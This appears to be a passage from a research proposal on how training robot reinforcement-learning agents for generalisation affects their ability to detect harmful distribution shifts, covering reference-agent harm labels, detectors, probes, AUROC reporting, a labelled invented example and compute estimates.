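*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) proposes a detector that ignores changes that don't hurt the robot's performance. This is sensible for one robot, but it makes agents hard to compare. An agent that generalises well can handle some changes that would hurt other agents, so it would be tested on detecting a different set of changes.

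The proposal instead labels each change by its effect on a fixed reference agent that is not itself under test:

harm = (return in familiar situations − return under the change) / return in familiar situations

Suppose the reference agent earns a reward of 100 in the familiar warehouse, 97 among purple tarpaulins and 40 when some floor panels are weak. The harm, measured as lost reward, is 3% for the tarpaulins and 60% for the weak panels. Changes that cause less than 5% harm could count as harmless and those that cause more than 20% as harmful. The doubtful cases in between would be left out. Damage that the reward doesn't measure would also count as harm.

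The choice of reference agent affects which changes count as harmful. A plain agent that steers by camera may fail because the walls are a new colour. Every recolouring would then count as harmful, and an augmented agent would be penalised for driving past the walls correctly without flagging them as new. A better reference is an agent that gets exact positions and speeds from the simulator, because a new wall colour cannot affect it but a collapsing floor can. However, this agent has no camera, so dirt on a lens cannot affect it either, and the plain agent is the better reference for camera faults.

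SADA's test suite, DMC-GB2, could supply the changes in appearance, though many of its alterations resemble those used in SADA's training and would have to be excluded. Wibowo and colleagues recommend stating which component each test changes and by how much, and claiming robustness only for the conditions tested. Müller and colleagues say the tests should also include things nobody would have listed beforehand, such as road workers or a traffic sign that the agent has never encountered, because designers can easily anticipate faults like random noise and train against them.

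### The same detectors in three places

Each detector would run on the raw observations, on features from several layers of the agent's network, and on the prediction errors of a separate world model shared by every group. Researchers would set each detector's threshold using familiar runs, so that the false-alarm rate is the same for every agent.

The measurement needs more than one type of detector, because a failing detector can look exactly like an agent losing its sensitivity to novelty. Random network distillation, a popular novelty score, trains one network to imitate another whose weights are random and fixed. The imitation should be poor on inputs unlike those in training, which gives those inputs a high score. But *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains why the imitation can be good even on unfamiliar inputs, which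 makes the score collapse. Nearest-neighbour distance, which held up on the compressed ResNet features, is a good second detector.

The separate world model also tests the common assumption that a world model's errors show when a policy is in an unfamiliar situation. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) uses the errors of DreamerV3's world model this way because the model and the policy learned from the same data. If one policy has also trained on altered images, the same model error may no longer be a good measure of what that policy can handle.

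Agents also differ in where they go, so some may never encounter the change. This problem led Sontakke and colleagues to active testing. The proposal is therefore to score every agent twice.

For the first score, the researchers pool recordings from all groups in equal shares and run them all through each agent's encoder. The agents' own choices have no effect, so any difference between groups comes from the features. If the raw-observation detector and the shared world model are fitted once on the pooled familiar recordings, each must give every group the same score, so a difference there would indicate a software error.

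For the second score, each agent chooses its own actions, which is the only way to find out whether a skilful policy hides a fault by correcting for it. Changes in dynamics have to be made while an agent is acting, even for the pooled recordings, as they are in the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues.

### A probe for information that an alarm misses

If the feature detector does badly on the shared recordings, the features may have lost the information, or the detector may be failing to use it. *Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) reports a clear case of the second problem. A pretrained robot policy received the same instructions in specific, ordinary and vague wording. With an ordinary output layer for estimating uncertainty, every estimate stayed almost constant across the three wordings. With a different layer on the same policy, all but one estimate rose as the wording became vaguer,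 so the policy's internal numbers already contained the difference.

To separate the two cases, the proposal adds a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to tell changed situations from familiar ones using only the agent's frozen features. The best examples are pairs of images that differ only in the change, such as the same aisle with grey tape and with red tape. A probe trained on such pairs can't succeed by responding to ledges instead of the change, as one of Trinh and colleagues' alarms did.

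A successful probe proves that the information is present, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it is missing. *ActProbe* reports that small probes struggle with robot policies whose features mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour. Researchers should try larger probes before concluding that the information is lost, and train one on the raw images to confirm that a probe can learn to detect the change.

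The probe learns from labels that no real alarm would have, so its score should not be counted as detection. To test whether anything learned from labels would work as an alarm, researchers have to hold out whole families of changes, for instance by training on changes in colour and lighting and testing on changes in friction. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that without held-out shifts, a monitor that seems to predict failure may only be recognising the alteration it was trained on.

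The difference can be large enough to reverse a ranking of detection methods. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) altered robot images with noise, colour shifts, blur or obstructions, and trained two detectors on two of these four kinds of alteration at a time. On the other two kinds, both detectors performed worse than an estimate of the robot's progress through its task, which had not been trained on altered images. That estimate had an AUROC of 0.960 over whole runs.

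Together, the comparisons distinguish several explanations for a drop in alarms.

| Result, compared with plain training | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Feature detector and probes both worse on shared recordings | The features have lost information |
| Feature detector worse on shared recordings, probe as good as before | The information remains, but the detector doesn't use it |
| Raw-observation detector worse, and only on the agent's own runs | The agent's behaviour hides or avoids the change |
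| Fewer alarms only for changes inside the new training range | Training has made the change familiar |

### What to report

Five results would be needed for each group.

- **Return under harmless change.** This shows whether the method improved generalisation at all. If it didn't, a loss of detection is just a loss.
- **AUROC for harmful against familiar situations.** A drop means that the alarm has become worse at noticing danger.
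- **AUROC for harmful against harmless changes.** A rise means that the alarm wastes less attention. On some pairs nobody could do better than 0.5. If red and yellow tape are both new and only the red marks a weak floor, nothing in the picture gives that away.
- **Delay**, with scores compared at matched times. The delay should also be set against the moment of damage, since ten steps are plenty if the floor gives way after thirty and useless if it gives way after five.
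- **Return as a function of help requested.** The same helper takes over from every agent on 5%, 10% or 20% of steps. Subtracting the agent's return without help, as YRC-Bench's results allow, keeps a good driver from getting credit for a bad alarm.

The two AUROCs should be reported separately, and so should detection and return, which SAIL-ON scored separately. Averaging either pair would hide the trade-off the experiment is meant to measure.

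### An invented example

Suppose a plain agent and an augmented agent have the same training return, and each drives 100 runs in three kinds of warehouse. The harmless change is purple tarpaulins, and the harmful one is weak panels marked with red tape. The numbers are made up.

| | Plain agent | Augmented agent |
|---|---|---|
| Return among tarpaulins | 60 | 95 |
| Alarms in familiar runs | 5 | 5 |
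| Alarms in harmless runs | 80 | 10 |
| Alarms in harmful runs | 90 | 60 |

The augmented agent's detector raises fewer than half as many alarms. If each run simply has an alarm or doesn't, then

AUROC = (1 + alarm rate in the first group − alarm rate in the second) / 2

Augmentation has made the alarm worse at telling harmful runs from familiar ones, where this measure falls from 0.925 to 0.775, but better at telling harmful runs from harmless ones, where it rises from 0.55 to 0.75.

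Which of them matters depends on how common each situation is and what mistakes cost. Take 1,000 runs, of which 890 are familiar, 100 have tarpaulins and 10 have weak panels. The plain agent's detector misses one weak-panel run on average and raises about 125 unnecessary alarms. The augmented agent's misses four and raises about 55. The augmented agent has three more misses and 70 fewer unnecessary alarms, so the two break even when a miss costs as much as 70/3, or about 23, unnecessary alarms. For a robot that might fall through a floor onto somebody, a miss surely costs more than that, and the plain agent has the better alarm. For one that might get a wheel stuck, the augmented agent probably does. (This counts only the alarms. The augmented agent also earns more among the tarpaulins.)

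If the probe detects the red tape as easily from the augmented agent's features as from the plain agent's, a better detector might recover the missing alarms without retraining the policy, which could change the decision again.

### What it would cost

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment of this size in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*. They trained 240 image encoders and 11,520 policies for a simulated robot finger that had to touch or push a cube. The encoders took about 0.62 years of computing on one graphics processor. Training and testing the policies took about 86.8 years of processor time, or under three days per policy.

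Träuble and colleagues first trained encoders to reconstruct images, then froze them while training the policies. They trained the encoders on cubes in eight colours but the policies on only four, so they could test colours that were new to the policy but familiar to the encoder, and others that were new to both. This distinction would be useful for studying novelty detection, because a detector that uses the encoder's features might respond differently to the two cases. The study measured only generalisation, but adding detectors to encoders like these would take little compute compared with training the policies.

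It also supports measuring generalisation directly, because return in training predicted return on colours that were new only to the policy, but not on colours that were new to the encoder as well. The researchers also trained small networks to predict facts such as the cube's position from the frozen features. How well these networks performed under a shift was a better predictor of how well the policies would. Training a policy to touch the cube took about 1,000 times as much computation as this test, so a new study could screen many encoders first and then train policies on the most informative ones.

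Freezing the encoder suits some of the eight groups better than others. Reconstruction, contrastive learning and inverse dynamics can all train an encoder on recordings, and so can bisimulation if the recordings include rewards. SADA's augmentation works through the critic and policy losses, so its encoder has to be trained together with the critic and policy, which takes more compute per agent.

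Testing eight groups in three environments, with ten random seeds per group in each, would require 240 agents, about 2% of the number of policies that Träuble and colleagues trained. But ten seeds may be too few. If AUROC varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of 0.05 × √(2/10), or about 0.022. A true drop of 0.04, the same size as the drop among the more accurate ResNets, could easily go unnoticed in a single environment. Using forty seeds would halve the standard error and bring the total to 960 agents, still less than a tenth of the number of policies in the earlier study.
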